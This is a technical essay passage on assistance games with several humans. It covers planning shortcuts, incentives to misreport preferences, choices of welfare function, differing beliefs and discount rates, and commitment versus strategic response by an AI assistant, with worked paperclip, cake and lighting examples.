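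The method modifies the *Bellman update*, the step in which a planner works backwards from the end of the game and computes the value of acting now from the values of later situations. Suppose the planner is evaluating a plan σ for the assistant. The plan consists of an action aᴿ now and a follow-up plan v(aᴴ) for each action the human might take. The planner has already computed α, the value of every follow-up plan for every state and every θ. The human's action is therefore worth

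Q(s, θ, aᴴ) = Σ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) α_{v(aᴴ)}(s′, θ), summed over the next states s′.

She takes the action with the highest Q. If rewards depend only on the state and θ, the value of the whole plan is

α_σ(s, θ) = R(s; θ) + γ max Q(s, θ, aᴴ), with the maximum over her actions.

This maximum replaces the search over prescriptions. The action space shrinks from |Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ| to |Aᴿ|, and the time and memory needed for each planning step fall by a factor of |Aᴴ|^|Θ|. The policy is still optimal because the maximum never discards the human's best action.

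The method depends on the human being fully informed and acting on her Q-values. She needn't be perfectly rational, because the planner can replace the maximum with any known rule that turns Q-values into choice probabilities. For example, she might pick each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where β is the noise parameter. The method also implicitly relies on the shared payoff. The α-values measure the reward of both players, so the planner can get the human's interests from the same numbers it uses for the assistant.

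Malik and colleagues tested the update on a cooking game in which the human and the assistant each add one ingredient or nothing at every step, and score a point if they complete the recipe the human wants. With two ingredients and three possible recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the modified one took 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the modified one took less than a third of a second even with six. In the solutions, the human often taught the assistant what she wanted through her actions. In one game, she wanted either a sandwich or tomato soup, and the assistant began by preparing meat. She then added tomatoes if she wanted soup and did nothing for a turn if she wanted a sandwich. Doing nothing would waste a turn if she were cooking alone, but here the assistant inferred that she wanted a sandwich, because she would have added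 tomatoes for soup.

### What goes wrong when the humans disagree

With several self-interested humans, the coordinator has no single payoff to maximise. A modeller could give it the welfare function W as its objective, and it would then find the best plan for the group, but the humans might not follow that plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that their reduction treats both players as if someone could program them to carry out a joint policy. This is fairly harmless with one human, because the best joint policy is a Nash equilibrium and she has no reason to depart from it. With several, a human who cares about her own reward and not about W may have a very good reason to depart from the plan.

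The two-person paperclip game shows how strong that reason can be. Suppose Ann and Bea move simultaneously, and their θs are independent, uniform on [0, 1], and unknown to each other. Consider a plan in which each player makes one of each item if her own θ is within d of 0.5, and otherwise makes two of the item she prefers.

An assistant that knows this plan averages the two people's expected θs. Someone who makes two paperclips has an expected θ of 0.75 + d/2, and someone who makes one of each has 0.5. If Ann does the former and Bea the latter, the average is 0.625 + d/4. This is above 5/9, so the assistant makes ninety paperclips, as it does if both of them make paperclips. The same holds for staples. The assistant makes fifty of each only if the two choose opposite items or both make one of each. Averaged over all values of θ, the expected reward per head, including a person's own two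 items, is

60.25 + 12.5d − 17d² − 90d³.

The best value of d is about 0.161, which yields about 61.45. An assistant that learned nothing would make the mixed batch every time, yielding 51.5 per head. One that observed both θs directly would reach about 62.04, so no plan can do better than that.

Now suppose Ann's θ is 0.6. Under the plan, she makes one of each and can expect 47.6. If she makes two paperclips instead, she can expect 53.8, mainly because the assistant will no longer make ninety staples when Bea wants them. She gains about 6.2, and Bea loses about 10. The assistant applies Bayes' rule correctly but still assumes that Ann is following the plan, so it concludes that her θ is above 0.661, with a mean of 0.83, and gives her true value a probability of zero.

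Like Ann, everyone to whom this plan assigns the mixed pair does better by ignoring it. The gain is only 0.08 for someone with a θ of 0.5, but it rises to 10 at the edges of the band. If Ann and Bea both always ignore this part of the plan, the assistant's replies stay the same and each can expect 60.25. Both would have agreed to the plan before learning their θs, since each could expect 1.2 more from it, but neither would keep to it afterwards.

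One might hope that some narrower band would be stable, but none is. Take a person right at the upper edge, with θ = 0.5 + d. If the plan is an equilibrium, she must be indifferent between one of each and two paperclips, since people just below her choose the former and people just above her the latter. Making two paperclips has three effects on her expected reward:

- She gets 2d more from her own items.
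- If Bea makes one of each, which has probability 2d, the batch changes from fifty of each to ninety paperclips, a change worth 90d − 5 to her.
- If Bea makes two staples, which has probability 0.5 − d, the batch changes from ninety staples to fifty of each, a change worth 90d + 5.

If Bea makes paperclips, the batch is the same either way. The probability-weighted effects add up to 2.5 + 32d + 90d², which is positive for every d, so no equilibrium with symmetric thresholds uses the mixed pair. Everyone makes her favourite item, and the expected reward is 60.25 per person. Teaching would have closed about two-thirds of the gap between this figure and the 62.04 expected with a fully informed assistant, but self-interested people would not choose to teach.

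The modified Bellman update also fails here. Ann's Q-values differ from the assistant's, so the planner needs a separate set of values for each person. Ann also isn't fully informed, because the value of her action depends on what Bea does, which depends on a θ that Ann can't see.

### When more information makes things worse

Free information never lowers a single decision-maker's expected payoff, because she can ignore it. The same is true of the best achievable expected payoff in a common-payoff game, because the coordinator can prescribe the action a player would have taken without the new observation.

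Emmons and colleagues extend this to games in which the assistant controls what the human sees. In one of their examples, a user asks for a list of available versions of a software package. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with the rest of the system but can't tell her, so it deletes the incompatible ones from the list. The shortened list by itself contains less information than the full one, but a user who knows the assistant's policy can also infer from it which versions will work. The team proved that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't make the human's observations less informative than they could be. If an optimal policy did withhold something, the assistant could reveal it and the human could reproduce the old, vaguer signal for herself, with no loss of reward.

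The result requires the human to play optimally. In another of their examples, a user must choose between two settings and makes more mistakes when the difference between them is small. If she reads a short summary, she learns only which setting is better, so she always chooses between an expected 4 points and 0. If she reads a full manual, she also learns the size of the difference, so she chooses between 1 and 0 half the time and between 7 and 0 the other half. With β = 1 she averages 3.93 points with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so the extra detail hurts her even though she and the assistant have the same interests.

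When people's interests compete, information can harm them even if they are all perfectly rational. Emmons and colleagues note that game theorists have long known of games in which new common knowledge leaves every player worse off. The paperclip game becomes one of these if a public coin toss decides who demonstrates first and the other person sees the result before making her own choice. If Bea goes first and makes two paperclips, Ann again replies with two staples whenever her θ is below about 0.553. Bea still does best to make her favourite item.

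Going second raises Ann's expected reward from 60.25 to 60.38 and lowers Bea's to 59.32. Since each has an even chance of either role, both can expect 59.85 before the toss. They would both prefer that neither could see what the other had done.

If Ann and Bea both cared only about the total, the same information would help. In one good plan, Bea goes first and makes one of each when her θ is within 0.18 of 0.5. If she makes two paperclips, Ann makes staples only when her own θ is below about 0.28, which is when the mixed batch is better for the two of them together. A mirror-image rule applies if Bea makes two staples, and Ann chooses freely if Bea makes one of each. This plan yields 61.53 per person.

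| What the second person knows | Each cares about herself | Both care about the total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the other's choice | 60.25 | 61.45 |
| The other's demonstration | 59.85 | at least 61.53 |

### Cases in which a reduction survives

**If all the humans maximise the total**, the game is common-payoff and the coordinator works as before. It now gives a prescription to each human, so it has |S| × |Θ₁| × … × |Θ_N| hidden states and |A₁|^|Θ₁| × … × |A_N|^|Θ_N| × |Aᴿ| actions. In the paperclip game, Ann would have no reason to deviate from the plan that yields 61.45. The plan's upper threshold of 0.661 is the θ at which her gain from switching to paperclips equals Bea's loss, both about 10. With a θ of 0.6, switching would gain Ann 6.2 and lose Bea 10, so Ann makes one of each as instructed.

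The resulting planning problem is still hard to solve. Two humans with three actions and ten possible θs each already give the coordinator about ten billion actions. The shortcut that Malik and colleagues found doesn't carry over directly, because even a well-meaning human doesn't know the others' θs.

A shared payoff also doesn't guarantee that people can make use of what they privately know. Garrido-Merchán describes two rescuers looking for a victim behind one of two doors. Each gets a private signal that is right 80 per cent of the time, and they can't talk. They score 10 if both choose the right door and −10 if both choose the wrong one. If choosing different doors scores −2, they should follow their signals, for an expected score of 5.36. If it scores −20, following the signals has an expected score of −0.4, and they do better to agree on a door in advance and ignore their signals,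 which has an expected score of 0. This problem is less severe in an assistance game if the assistant moves last and sees everyone's actions, since it can then combine some of their private information. But well-meaning humans whose own actions have to fit together can still face it.

**The humans follow fixed, known policies.** If the assistant knows the probability with which each person takes each action, given the state and her θᵢ, the game is the hidden-goal model with several people, and it reduces to a POMDP in which the assistant chooses only among its own |Aᴿ| actions. The humans may disagree to any extent, because only the assistant is maximising anything, and its objective is W. Their policies can even depend on the past, provided they do so through a limited memory that the modeller can add to the state.

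The most convenient assumption is that the humans' policies are fixed. Designers who fit a model of human behaviour to recorded data make this assumption whether or not they intend to. Garrido-Merchán describes treating other players as part of the environment as exact when their policies are frozen and false when the players are learning. In the simultaneous paperclip game, an assistant that expects each person to make her own favourite item happens to be right, because self-interested people also do this in equilibrium. When the people move in turn, the assistant is wrong about the second person. It might have learned her policy from data gathered before she could see her colleague's choice, or before she knew that an assistant was watching.

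**When everyone's rewards are common knowledge**, the assistant has nothing to infer. With one human, the pair can then be treated as one decision-maker, which Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe as a centralised "hive mind" that solves a Markov decision process over the pair's joint actions. With several humans who want different things, the game is still an ordinary general-sum Markov game, even though the players see the state and know one another's payoffs.

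In apprenticeship learning this makes little difference. The assistant moves last and already knows what everyone wants, so nobody can influence it by distorting her demonstration. Ann and Bea would make their favourite items and the assistant would choose the best batch for them both, which gives the figure of 62.04. In longer games the conflict remains. If Ann and Bea drew on the same supply of wire, for instance, Ann might use it up on paperclips before Bea could turn it into staples, and the assistant's plan would have to account for what both of them do.

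Computing a solution also becomes harder. A Markov decision process can be solved in polynomial time, but Garrido-Merchán lists the corresponding problem for general-sum Markov games as PPAD-complete, even over a finite horizon. A PPAD-complete problem always has a solution, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one.

Outside these cases, the modeller has a game with both private information and conflicting aims. Under certain conditions, the modeller can still use common information to turn it into an equivalent game in which all the players know the same things, as Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues (2012) showed in *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information*. But the modeller must then find an equilibrium at each step, where the coordinator would have looked for the best prescriptions.

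## Choosing the objective the assistant maximises

However much the humans disagree, the assistant has a single objective, the welfare function W. The rest of the game doesn't determine W, so the modeller has to choose it, and the choice also affects how much the assistant must learn about people. The usual candidates are:

- the *sum*, R₁ + … + R_N
- the *weighted sum*, w₁R₁ + … + w_N R_N, whose weights set how much each person counts
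- the *minimum*, min(R₁, …, R_N), which is the reward of whoever does worst

Different objectives can lead to different actions even when the assistant knows exactly what everyone wants. Suppose it knows that Ann's θ is 0.52 and Bea's is 0.9. Ninety paperclips are worth 46.8 to Ann and 81 to Bea, while fifty of each item are worth 50 to both. An assistant that maximises the sum makes the paperclips, for a total of 127.8 instead of 100. An assistant that maximises the minimum makes the mixed batch, because the minimum is then 50 instead of 46.8. An assistant that maximises a weighted sum would make the mixed batch only if Ann had at least about 91 per cent of the weight.

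The main argument for a weighted sum is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955 and that Pitis (2023) restates in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*. If the assistant and all the humans maximise expected utility using the same probabilities, and the assistant is indifferent between two options whenever every human is, then its objective must be a weighted sum of theirs, plus a constant. The theorem does not determine the weights, and they are guaranteed to be positive only if the assistant must also prefer one option to another whenever at least one human does and no human has the opposite preference.

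### Putting rewards on a common scale

To maximise a sum, the assistant has to know how strongly people feel about all the options, since their favourites alone don't determine the best compromise. It also has to know how a unit of Ann's reward compares with a unit of Bea's, and it can't learn this by watching them. A person's choices determine her rewards only up to a positive multiple and an added constant. Ann would act the same way if all her rewards were ten times as large. The larger rewards wouldn't change what an assistant helping only Ann does, but they can change what an assistant helping both Ann and Bea makes.

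| How the modeller scales the rewards | Sum for ninety paperclips | Sum for fifty of each | The assistant makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 127.8 | 100 | paperclips |
| Ann's rewards multiplied by ten | 549 | 550 | fifty of each |
| Each person's rewards for the three batches sum to 1 | 0.91 | 0.71 | paperclips |
| Each person's best batch is worth 1 and her worst 0 | 1.53 | 1.57 | fifty of each |

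The minimum is just as sensitive to scale, but in the opposite direction. If Ann's rewards are multiplied by ten, Bea is worse off whichever batch the assistant makes, so it makes the paperclips that Bea wants. People therefore have a reason to exaggerate their rewards under a sum and to understate them under a minimum. Adding a constant to one person's rewards can also change which option has the highest minimum, though not which has the highest sum. Giving Ann an extra 50 points on every batch, for example, would again lead the assistant to make paperclips. To use the minimum, a modeller has to decide what counts as zero for each person as well as what counts as one unit.

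Mistakes in people's behaviour don't settle the scale either. If Ann chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(βR), then multiplying R by ten and dividing β by ten leaves her behaviour unchanged. A modeller who assumes the same β for everyone can infer a scale from the data, but only by treating consistency as strength of feeling. Someone who picks the better of two options 95 per cent of the time will seem to care roughly three times as much as someone who picks it 73 per cent of the time, though the first person may just be more careful.

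So the modeller needs a convention. In their July paper, Fickinger and colleagues consider people choosing from a fixed list of options, and assume that each person's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1 over the list. They don't justify this assumption, which amounts to giving everyone the same number of points to spread over the options. Someone who urgently needs one option can therefore end up with the same numbers as someone who mildly prefers it.

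The result also depends on how the options are listed. Suppose Ann's rewards for red and blue pens are 0.8 and 0.2, and Bea's are 0.1 and 0.9. Blue wins by 1.1 to 0.9. Then the supplier lists two brands of blue pen, which Ann and Bea each consider equally good. Rescaled to sum to 1, Ann's rewards become 0.67 for red and 0.17 for each blue brand, and Bea's become 0.05 and 0.47. Red now wins by 0.72 to 0.64, although neither person's preferences have changed.

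This convention makes no difference in the paperclip game, which is already normalised. The weights on paperclips and staples sum to 1, so a person's rewards for the three batches add up to 140 whatever her θ is. Setting each person's best batch to 1 and worst to 0 does change the outcome. It treats the gap of 6.8 between Ann's best and worst batches as equal in importance to Bea's gap of 72, which seems hard to justify here, but no observation of Ann and Bea could prove it wrong.

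A modeller can avoid the question of units by multiplying people's rewards instead of adding them. Multiplying Ann's rewards by ten then multiplies every product by ten, so the ranking stays the same. But the product still depends on where each person's zero is set. In bargaining theory, the zero is usually what each person would get if no agreement were reached, but an assistance game doesn't always have an obvious equivalent.

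### When the assistant is unsure what people want

If the assistant maximises a sum or weighted sum of people's rewards, it needs only the mean of its belief about each person's rewards and can ignore how those rewards vary together, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. This is why it could average Ann's and Bea's mean θs in the two-person paperclip game.

When W is the minimum of the principals' utilities, the assistant's choice can depend on whether it averages over outcomes before or after applying W, which is why it should apply W first. Suppose option A gives two people utilities of (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal chance, as in the earlier example, and option B gives them (0.4, 0.4) for certain. An assistant that averages first gets mean utilities of (0.5, 0.5) for A, so it values A at 0.5 and B at 0.4, and chooses A. An assistant that applies W first values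 A at 0, because one person gets 0 in each outcome, and chooses B.

To apply W first, the assistant must know the joint distribution of people's rewards. If A were equally likely to give (1, 1) or (0, 0), each person's prospects would be the same as before, but the mean of the minimum would be 0.5 and the assistant should choose A. If the two rewards were independent, the mean of the minimum would be 0.25 and the assistant should choose B. Separate beliefs about each person are therefore enough only if their reward parameters are independent.

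Whether B is the better choice depends on where the uncertainty comes from. If A is a coin toss that hasn't happened yet, both people expect 0.5 from it and prefer it to B, so an assistant that chooses B overrules a unanimous preference. Maximising the minimum of the means avoids this but breaks another of Harsanyi's conditions. Someone who maximises expected utility and is indifferent between two outcomes must value a coin toss between them the same as either one. By the minimum of the means, however, (1, 0) for certain and (0, 1) for certain are each worth 0, while a coin toss between them is worth 0.5.

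In an assistance game, the assistant is usually uncertain about what people want, but the people themselves already know. One of the two knows that A is worth nothing to her and prefers B, so choosing B doesn't overrule a shared preference. If the assistant chooses A a hundred times and the same person loses every time, she ends up with 0, compared with 40 from B. If a fresh coin toss decides the loser each time, the one who does worse can expect a total of about 46, so A is better as long as W applies to total rewards.

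### When people disagree about the world

Ann and Bea want different things, but they share the prior P₀ and the transition probabilities T, so they agree on how the world works. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) and *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) drop the assumption of shared beliefs. In their model, two people agree on a policy for a machine before it starts to act. Person j has her own utility function Uⱼ and her own probabilities Pⱼ for what will happen, and each knows what the other believes. They want a *Pareto-optimal* policy, which means that no other policy would be better for one of them without being worse for the other, each judging by her own beliefs.

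The machine can pick at random between policies at the start, so the pairs of expected utilities that the two people can reach form a convex set. Every point on the outer edge of a convex set maximises some weighted sum. A Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximises

w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]

for some non-negative weights, where Eⱼ is an expectation under person j's beliefs.

Now consider the machine's choice at a later moment, after it has taken actions a and made observations o. Person j's expected utility is an average over all the histories that might occur, and this particular history counts in proportion to the probability she gives it. That probability is the chance that the policy chooses the actions a, multiplied by Pⱼ(o | a), her probability for the observations given those actions. The first factor is the same for both people, so it doesn't affect which action is best. The machine should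 therefore choose the next action x to maximise

w₁P₁(o | a)E₁[U₁ | a, o, x] + w₂P₂(o | a)E₂[U₂ | a, o, x].

The machine uses each person's own beliefs to judge what is good for her, and it multiplies her weight by the probability she gave to what it has actually observed. Suppose two people start with equal weights, and the machine observes something to which one gave probability 0.9 and the other 0.1. The products are 0.45 and 0.05, which become weights of 0.9 and 0.1 when rescaled to sum to 1. After another observation like this, the weights would be about 0.99 and 0.01. Bayes' rule uses the same calculation to work out whose view of the world is correct, but here the better predictor also gets more of what she wants. If both people always give the observations the same probability, the weights never change, and the result is Harsanyi's weighted sum.

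Critch and Russell illustrate this with a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 27, compared with 20 if the robot halves it. No fixed weights lead to this policy, because a robot with equal or nearly equal weights always halves the cake, and one with very unequal weights always gives it to the same person. With shifting weights, Alice's weight is 0.9 once the robot sees a red cake, and giving her all of it scores 27, against 20 for halving it. The robot follows this policy only if the disagreement is fairly large. If Alice and Bob were each only 60 per cent sure, it would halve the cake.

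Alice and Bob have in effect bet on the cake's colour, and they can't both be right about the odds. If the true probability of a red cake is p, Alice can expect 30p and Bob 30(1 − p). Halving the cake would give each of them 20, and no value of p makes the bet worth that much to both.

Economists call this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*, because people reach it only when their differences in taste and belief cancel out. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) describe two gentlemen who both prefer a duel to no duel because each is at least 85 per cent sure he will win, and argue that this agreement alone gives society no reason to endorse the duel. Mongin (2016), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that such agreement can arise wherever people apply the Pareto principle, not only when their probabilities differ.

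Several proposals would rule out the cake bet:

- Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler require society to respect unanimous indifference only between options whose probabilities everyone agrees on. They prove that society's utility function must then be a linear combination of the individuals' utilities, and its beliefs a linear combination of their beliefs. With equal weights, the robot would give red and green even odds and cut the cake in half.
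- Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No‐Betting‐Pareto Dominance*, accept a unanimous preference only if some single belief, held by everyone, could justify it for each person. No value of p does this for the cake bet.
- Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, in *Pareto efficiency with different beliefs*, require everyone to prefer the change under each person's beliefs. By Alice's beliefs, Bob can expect only 3 from the bet.

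*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) studies people who each hold a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. It proves that a version of the Pareto principle can conflict with respecting everyone's tastes, even if everyone holds the same set.

Critch largely accepts the objection. In an interview about this work, he told Filan (2020) that he doesn't regard the result as a recommendation and that he expects bad outcomes from the behaviour it describes. He studies it because people have to agree to share a machine before it can serve them both. If refusing to share the machine would get Alice something worth 22 to her, she would turn down half the cake but accept the bet. A plan that isn't Pareto-optimal risks losing someone's consent unnecessarily, and Critch and Russell worry that countries which can't agree on a shared system will race to build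 their own.

This is a good reply when people can walk away, but not when the assistant already serves them all and the modeller is choosing W to measure how well they do. Pitis also points out that the bargain is poor for the group if the assistant knows more about the world than the humans do. It would then be better to judge everyone's rewards by the assistant's probabilities. Even as a theory of agreement, the result is incomplete because it doesn't determine the starting weights. For example, always giving Alice the whole cake is also Pareto-optimal. Critch notes that people may also have a reason to misstate their beliefs and outside options.

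A principal may also regret agreeing to a shared policy once the evidence favours another principal's beliefs. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, simulated an agent crossing a frozen lake for two principals with different goals. The first believed that every move would succeed, and the second believed that moves would fail a fifth of the time. When moves always succeeded, the agent initially headed for the second principal's goal. After eight successes in a row, to which the second principal had assigned a probability of only about 0.17, it turned towards the first principal's goal. The second principal's own estimate of her future reward then fell sharply.

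The agent's moves could fail, and its first one did. The first principal had thought failure impossible, so her weight dropped permanently to zero. This seems a harsh penalty for overconfidence, and she would have strong reason to stop cooperating.

### When people discount the future differently

So far, everyone in the game has also had the same discount factor γ. Suppose instead that Ann's is 0.5 and Bea's is 0.9. At each step the assistant can either entertain Ann, worth 0.5 to her, or do a chore for Bea, worth 0.3 to her. W is the sum of their discounted rewards. Pitis uses these numbers for one person choosing between play and work, but they apply equally well to two people.

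| Plan | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| Always entertain Ann | 1.00 |
| Always do chores | 3.00 |
| Entertain Ann once, then always do chores | 3.20 |
| Entertain Ann twice, then always do chores | 3.18 |

The best plan is to entertain Ann once and then do chores. But if the assistant adds up their discounted rewards afresh at each step, it faces the same choice every time and keeps putting the chores off. It therefore always entertains Ann, which is the worst of the four plans.

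The assistant changes its plan because the original calculation multiplied the value of Ann's rewards from the second step onward by 0.5 and Bea's by 0.9, while the new calculation omits these factors. To keep to the original plan, it must multiply each person's weight by her discount factor at every step. If the weights start equal, Ann's share of the total weight falls to 0.36 after one step and 0.003 after ten.

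Pitis proves that this problem is general. Suppose the assistant must meet Harsanyi's conditions, give everyone some influence, and rank tomorrow's plans the same way today as it will tomorrow. If people's discount factors can differ, no Markov reward (one that depends only on the current state and action) can represent the group. The modeller can solve this by adding one number per person to the state to record how that person's weight has changed. If the discount factors are constant, adding just the current time step to the state is enough.

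Jackson and Yariv (2015) proved in *Collective dynamic choice* that any efficient way of combining different time preferences is inconsistent over time unless one person dictates the choice. Millner and Heal (2016) reply in *Collective Intertemporal Choice* that this result assumes the group must evaluate the future in the same way at every date. If the weights on members' preferences can change with time, the group can be consistent, and they derive the same shrinking weights as Pitis.

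The formula is also a special case of the one for different beliefs. A discount factor of 0.5 has the same effect on someone's choices as a belief that the world has an even chance of ending after each step. Each step the world survives is then evidence against that belief and reduces that person's weight. But the objection to betting has less force here, because impatience is usually a taste, and Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler distinguish tastes from beliefs on the grounds that only beliefs can be mistaken. Ann does get the early fun she wanted.

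Millner and Heal make a similar point with twins who inherit a fortune. Ada is impatient and Bertha is patient, and a planner gives them equal shares. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of hers. A planner who evaluates the future the same way at every date would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada. Millner and Heal expect most people to find this unfair.

Fixing the plan at the start is harder to defend when the people change. Millner and Heal think that successive generations deciding how fast to extract a country's oil would each apply their own weights, and Pitis objects to binding later generations to the first one's preferences. As a compromise, he suggests that the assistant blend the weights it has carried forward with those of the present generation. He tested this on a version of the example in which people gradually come to want entertainment every tenth step. When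 the old weights made up 90 per cent of the blend, the assistant entertained once, did chores for 14 steps and then switched to the new pattern. The first generation lost only about 3 per cent of the value of its preferred plan.

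## Deciding whether the assistant commits to a rule or responds as a player

Once the modeller has chosen W, the assistant can pursue it in two ways. Before the humans act, a *committed planner* fixes a rule that maps their actions to its own, and it keeps to that rule even where it would later prefer another action. A *strategic assistant* instead takes whichever action has the highest expected welfare at each moment, given its current belief, which makes it another player in the game.

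When the assistant commits to a rule first, game theorists call the arrangement *leader–follower* or *Stackelberg* play. The leader picks and announces a policy, anticipating that the followers will choose their best responses to it. The two-phase games of Fickinger and colleagues work this way, because the assistant is a fixed function of the demonstrations and each human chooses a best response to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead treated the assistant as a player whose policy is a best response to the human's.

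### One human

With one human, the assistant can reach the same best result whether it commits to a rule or responds as a player. If it commits, it chooses the rule that does best once the human has responded to it. Since she has the same payoff, her response is the one the assistant would choose for her, so together they reach the best joint plan. That plan is also a Nash equilibrium, so an assistant that responds as a player can follow the same policy without being bound to it.

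Commitment can still help the human and the assistant coordinate. The one-human paperclip game has a second equilibrium in which making two staples means "make paperclips", and a strategic assistant could get stuck in it. A committed planner can announce the natural code, in which making two paperclips means "make paperclips", and the human will use it.

Commitment can also help when the human is wrong about how the world works. *Multi-View Decision Processes*, by Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, studies an AI and a human who share a reward function but disagree about the transition probabilities. Its example is a driver who overrides a self-driving car because she gives too much weight to rare events. The AI knows the true probabilities and commits to a policy, and the human best-responds according to her own probabilities. The best commitment does at least as well as a policy that assumes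 she sees the world correctly, and at most as well as a joint plan that she would follow exactly. Finding it is NP-hard, partly because her choice at each step depends on everything the AI has committed to do later. If the two agree about the transition probabilities, the problem reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process.

### Two people who share a setting

With two humans, the models give different results even when everyone understands the world perfectly. Suppose Ann and Bea share an office and the assistant sets the brightness of the lights, x, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each has an ideal point θᵢ, drawn independently and uniformly from [0, 1], and loses (x − θᵢ)². Each knows only her own ideal point. They send messages to the assistant, whose objective is to minimise their total loss. The messages themselves don't directly affect anyone's loss. *Communication for Public Goods* (Kawamura,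 2008) analyses this game for any number of people and a decision-maker who cannot commit.

Let m be the midpoint between the two ideal points. The average of the two losses is

(θ₁ − θ₂)²/4 + (x − m)².

The first term comes from the disagreement between the two people, and the assistant can't reduce it. The expected value of (θ₁ − θ₂)² is 1/6, so this term averages 1/24. An assistant that knew both ideal points would set x = m and leave each person with an expected loss of 1/24. The second term is the extra loss per person from choosing any setting other than m. If the assistant always chooses 1/2, the expected extra loss is the variance of m, which is also 1/24.

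### Why people exaggerate

Suppose the assistant asks Ann and Bea for their ideal points, believes the answers and sets x halfway between them. Ann's ideal point is 0.7. She doesn't know Bea's, but on average it is 0.5, so if both tell the truth she can expect a setting of 0.6. If she says 0.9 instead, she can expect 0.7.

Ann's loss is quadratic, so her expected loss is the squared distance between the expected setting and her ideal point, plus the variance of the setting. Ann can't change the variance, which comes from Bea's message, so only the expected setting matters to her here.

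Ann's report moves the setting by only half as much as she would like, so she doubles her distance from 1/2. If she prefers 0.4, she reports 0.3, and if she prefers anything above 0.75, she reports 1. The only preference she has no reason to exaggerate is exactly 0.5, because she already expects Bea's report to leave the setting there. She exaggerates because the assistant gives Bea half the weight, and her message is her only means of getting some of it back. She bears Bea no ill will and does not dispute the assistant's view of what is good for her.

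The assistant might try to correct for this by halving every reported distance from 1/2. But if Ann knows this, she has a reason to double her distance again. Whenever the assistant could work out her exact ideal point from her message, she would prefer to send the message of someone twice as far from the centre. Kawamura proves that with two or more people, no equilibrium reveals everyone's ideal point.

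### What a strategic assistant can learn

People can still report truthfully if their messages are vaguer. Suppose each person says only whether her ideal point is above or below 1/2. Someone who says "above" has an expected ideal point of 3/4, so the assistant chooses 3/4 if both say "above", 1/4 if both say "below", and 1/2 if they differ. Ann can then expect the assistant's choice to average 0.625 if she says "above" and 0.375 if she says "below". Everyone above 1/2 is closer to 0.625 and everyone below it is closer to 0.375, so both people tell the truth, and neither can exaggerate because there is no stronger message to send.

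The assistant's error is the average of its errors about the two people, and these are independent. The extra loss is therefore half the variance that remains in its belief about one person's ideal point. After either message, that person's ideal point is uniform on an interval of length 1/2, which has variance 1/48, so the extra loss is 1/96.

Finer messages are possible near the centre, where people have less reason to exaggerate. In the most informative equilibrium Kawamura finds, the messages divide the scale at 0.414 and 0.586, then at 0.485 and 0.515, and so on without end. Each cut is about 0.17 times as far from 1/2 as the one before. A person at a cut is indifferent between the two neighbouring messages. For example, someone who wants 0.586 can expect a setting of 0.646 if she sends the outer message, which covers everyone up to 1, and 0.525 if she sends the next one in. Both are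 0.061 from what she wants.

An interval of length L contains a fraction L of people and leaves a variance of L²/12, so the average remaining variance is the sum of L³/12 over all the intervals. The cubes of the lengths add up to 1/7, so the average variance is 1/84 and the extra loss is 1/168.

About 83 per cent of people still send one of the two outermost messages. The same would happen on a questionnaire with five answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". With two respondents, each "strongly" answer would cover 17/41 of the scale and the neutral answer 1/41. An assistant that took "strongly" literally would badly misjudge most of the people who chose it.

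### What a committed planner can do

A planner that commits can let people have as much influence as they want, within limits. Suppose it announces this rule:

x = 1/2 + c₁ + c₂,

where cᵢ is person i's reported deviation from 1/2, capped at 1/6 in either direction. Ann now gets the full effect of her report. Bea's capped deviation averages zero if she tells the truth, so an Ann at 0.6 who reports 0.6 can expect exactly 0.6. If she is at 0.7, the nearest she can get is 0.667, and reporting 0.7 achieves that. Exaggeration gains her nothing.

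The rule is deliberately inaccurate. The midpoint m counts half of each person's deviation, and this rule counts either all of it or 1/6.

- A third of people are within 1/6 of the centre. The rule counts their deviations twice as heavily as it should, and the error, half the deviation, is uniform between −1/12 and 1/12.
- For everyone else the error runs from 1/12 too much, just beyond the cap, to 1/12 too little at the ends of the scale. It is uniform over the same range.

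The mean squared error is (1/12)²/3 = 1/432 per person. The errors of two people are independent and average zero, so their variances add, and the extra loss is 1/216. No other cap does better, because people beyond it have an average deviation of 1/3, and the assistant should ideally count half of that, which is exactly 1/6.

Another rule sets x at the median of the two reports and 1/2. Given Bea's report, Ann can get any setting between it and 1/2, but no other. If she tells the truth, she gets her ideal point when it lies in that range and the nearer end of the range when it doesn't. So telling the truth is best for her whatever Bea does, which makes this a straightforward mechanism. The rule chooses 1/2 when the reports are on opposite sides of it, and the more moderate report when they are on the same side. In both cases, x's distance from m is half the difference between the two reports'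 distances from 1/2, and the extra loss is 1/96.

| What the assistant does | Extra loss per head | Share of the gain from full information |
|---|---|---|
| Knows both ideal points | 0 | 100% |
| Commits to the capped sum | 1/216 | 89% |
| Responds strategically, most informative equilibrium | 1/168 | 86% |
| Responds strategically, two messages | 1/96 | 75% |
| Commits to the median of the reports and 1/2 | 1/96 | 75% |
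| Ignores both people | 1/24 | 0% |

Committing to the capped sum cuts the extra loss by 22 per cent compared with the best strategic outcome. This reduction is only about 3 per cent of the total loss, most of which comes from the disagreement between Ann and Bea.

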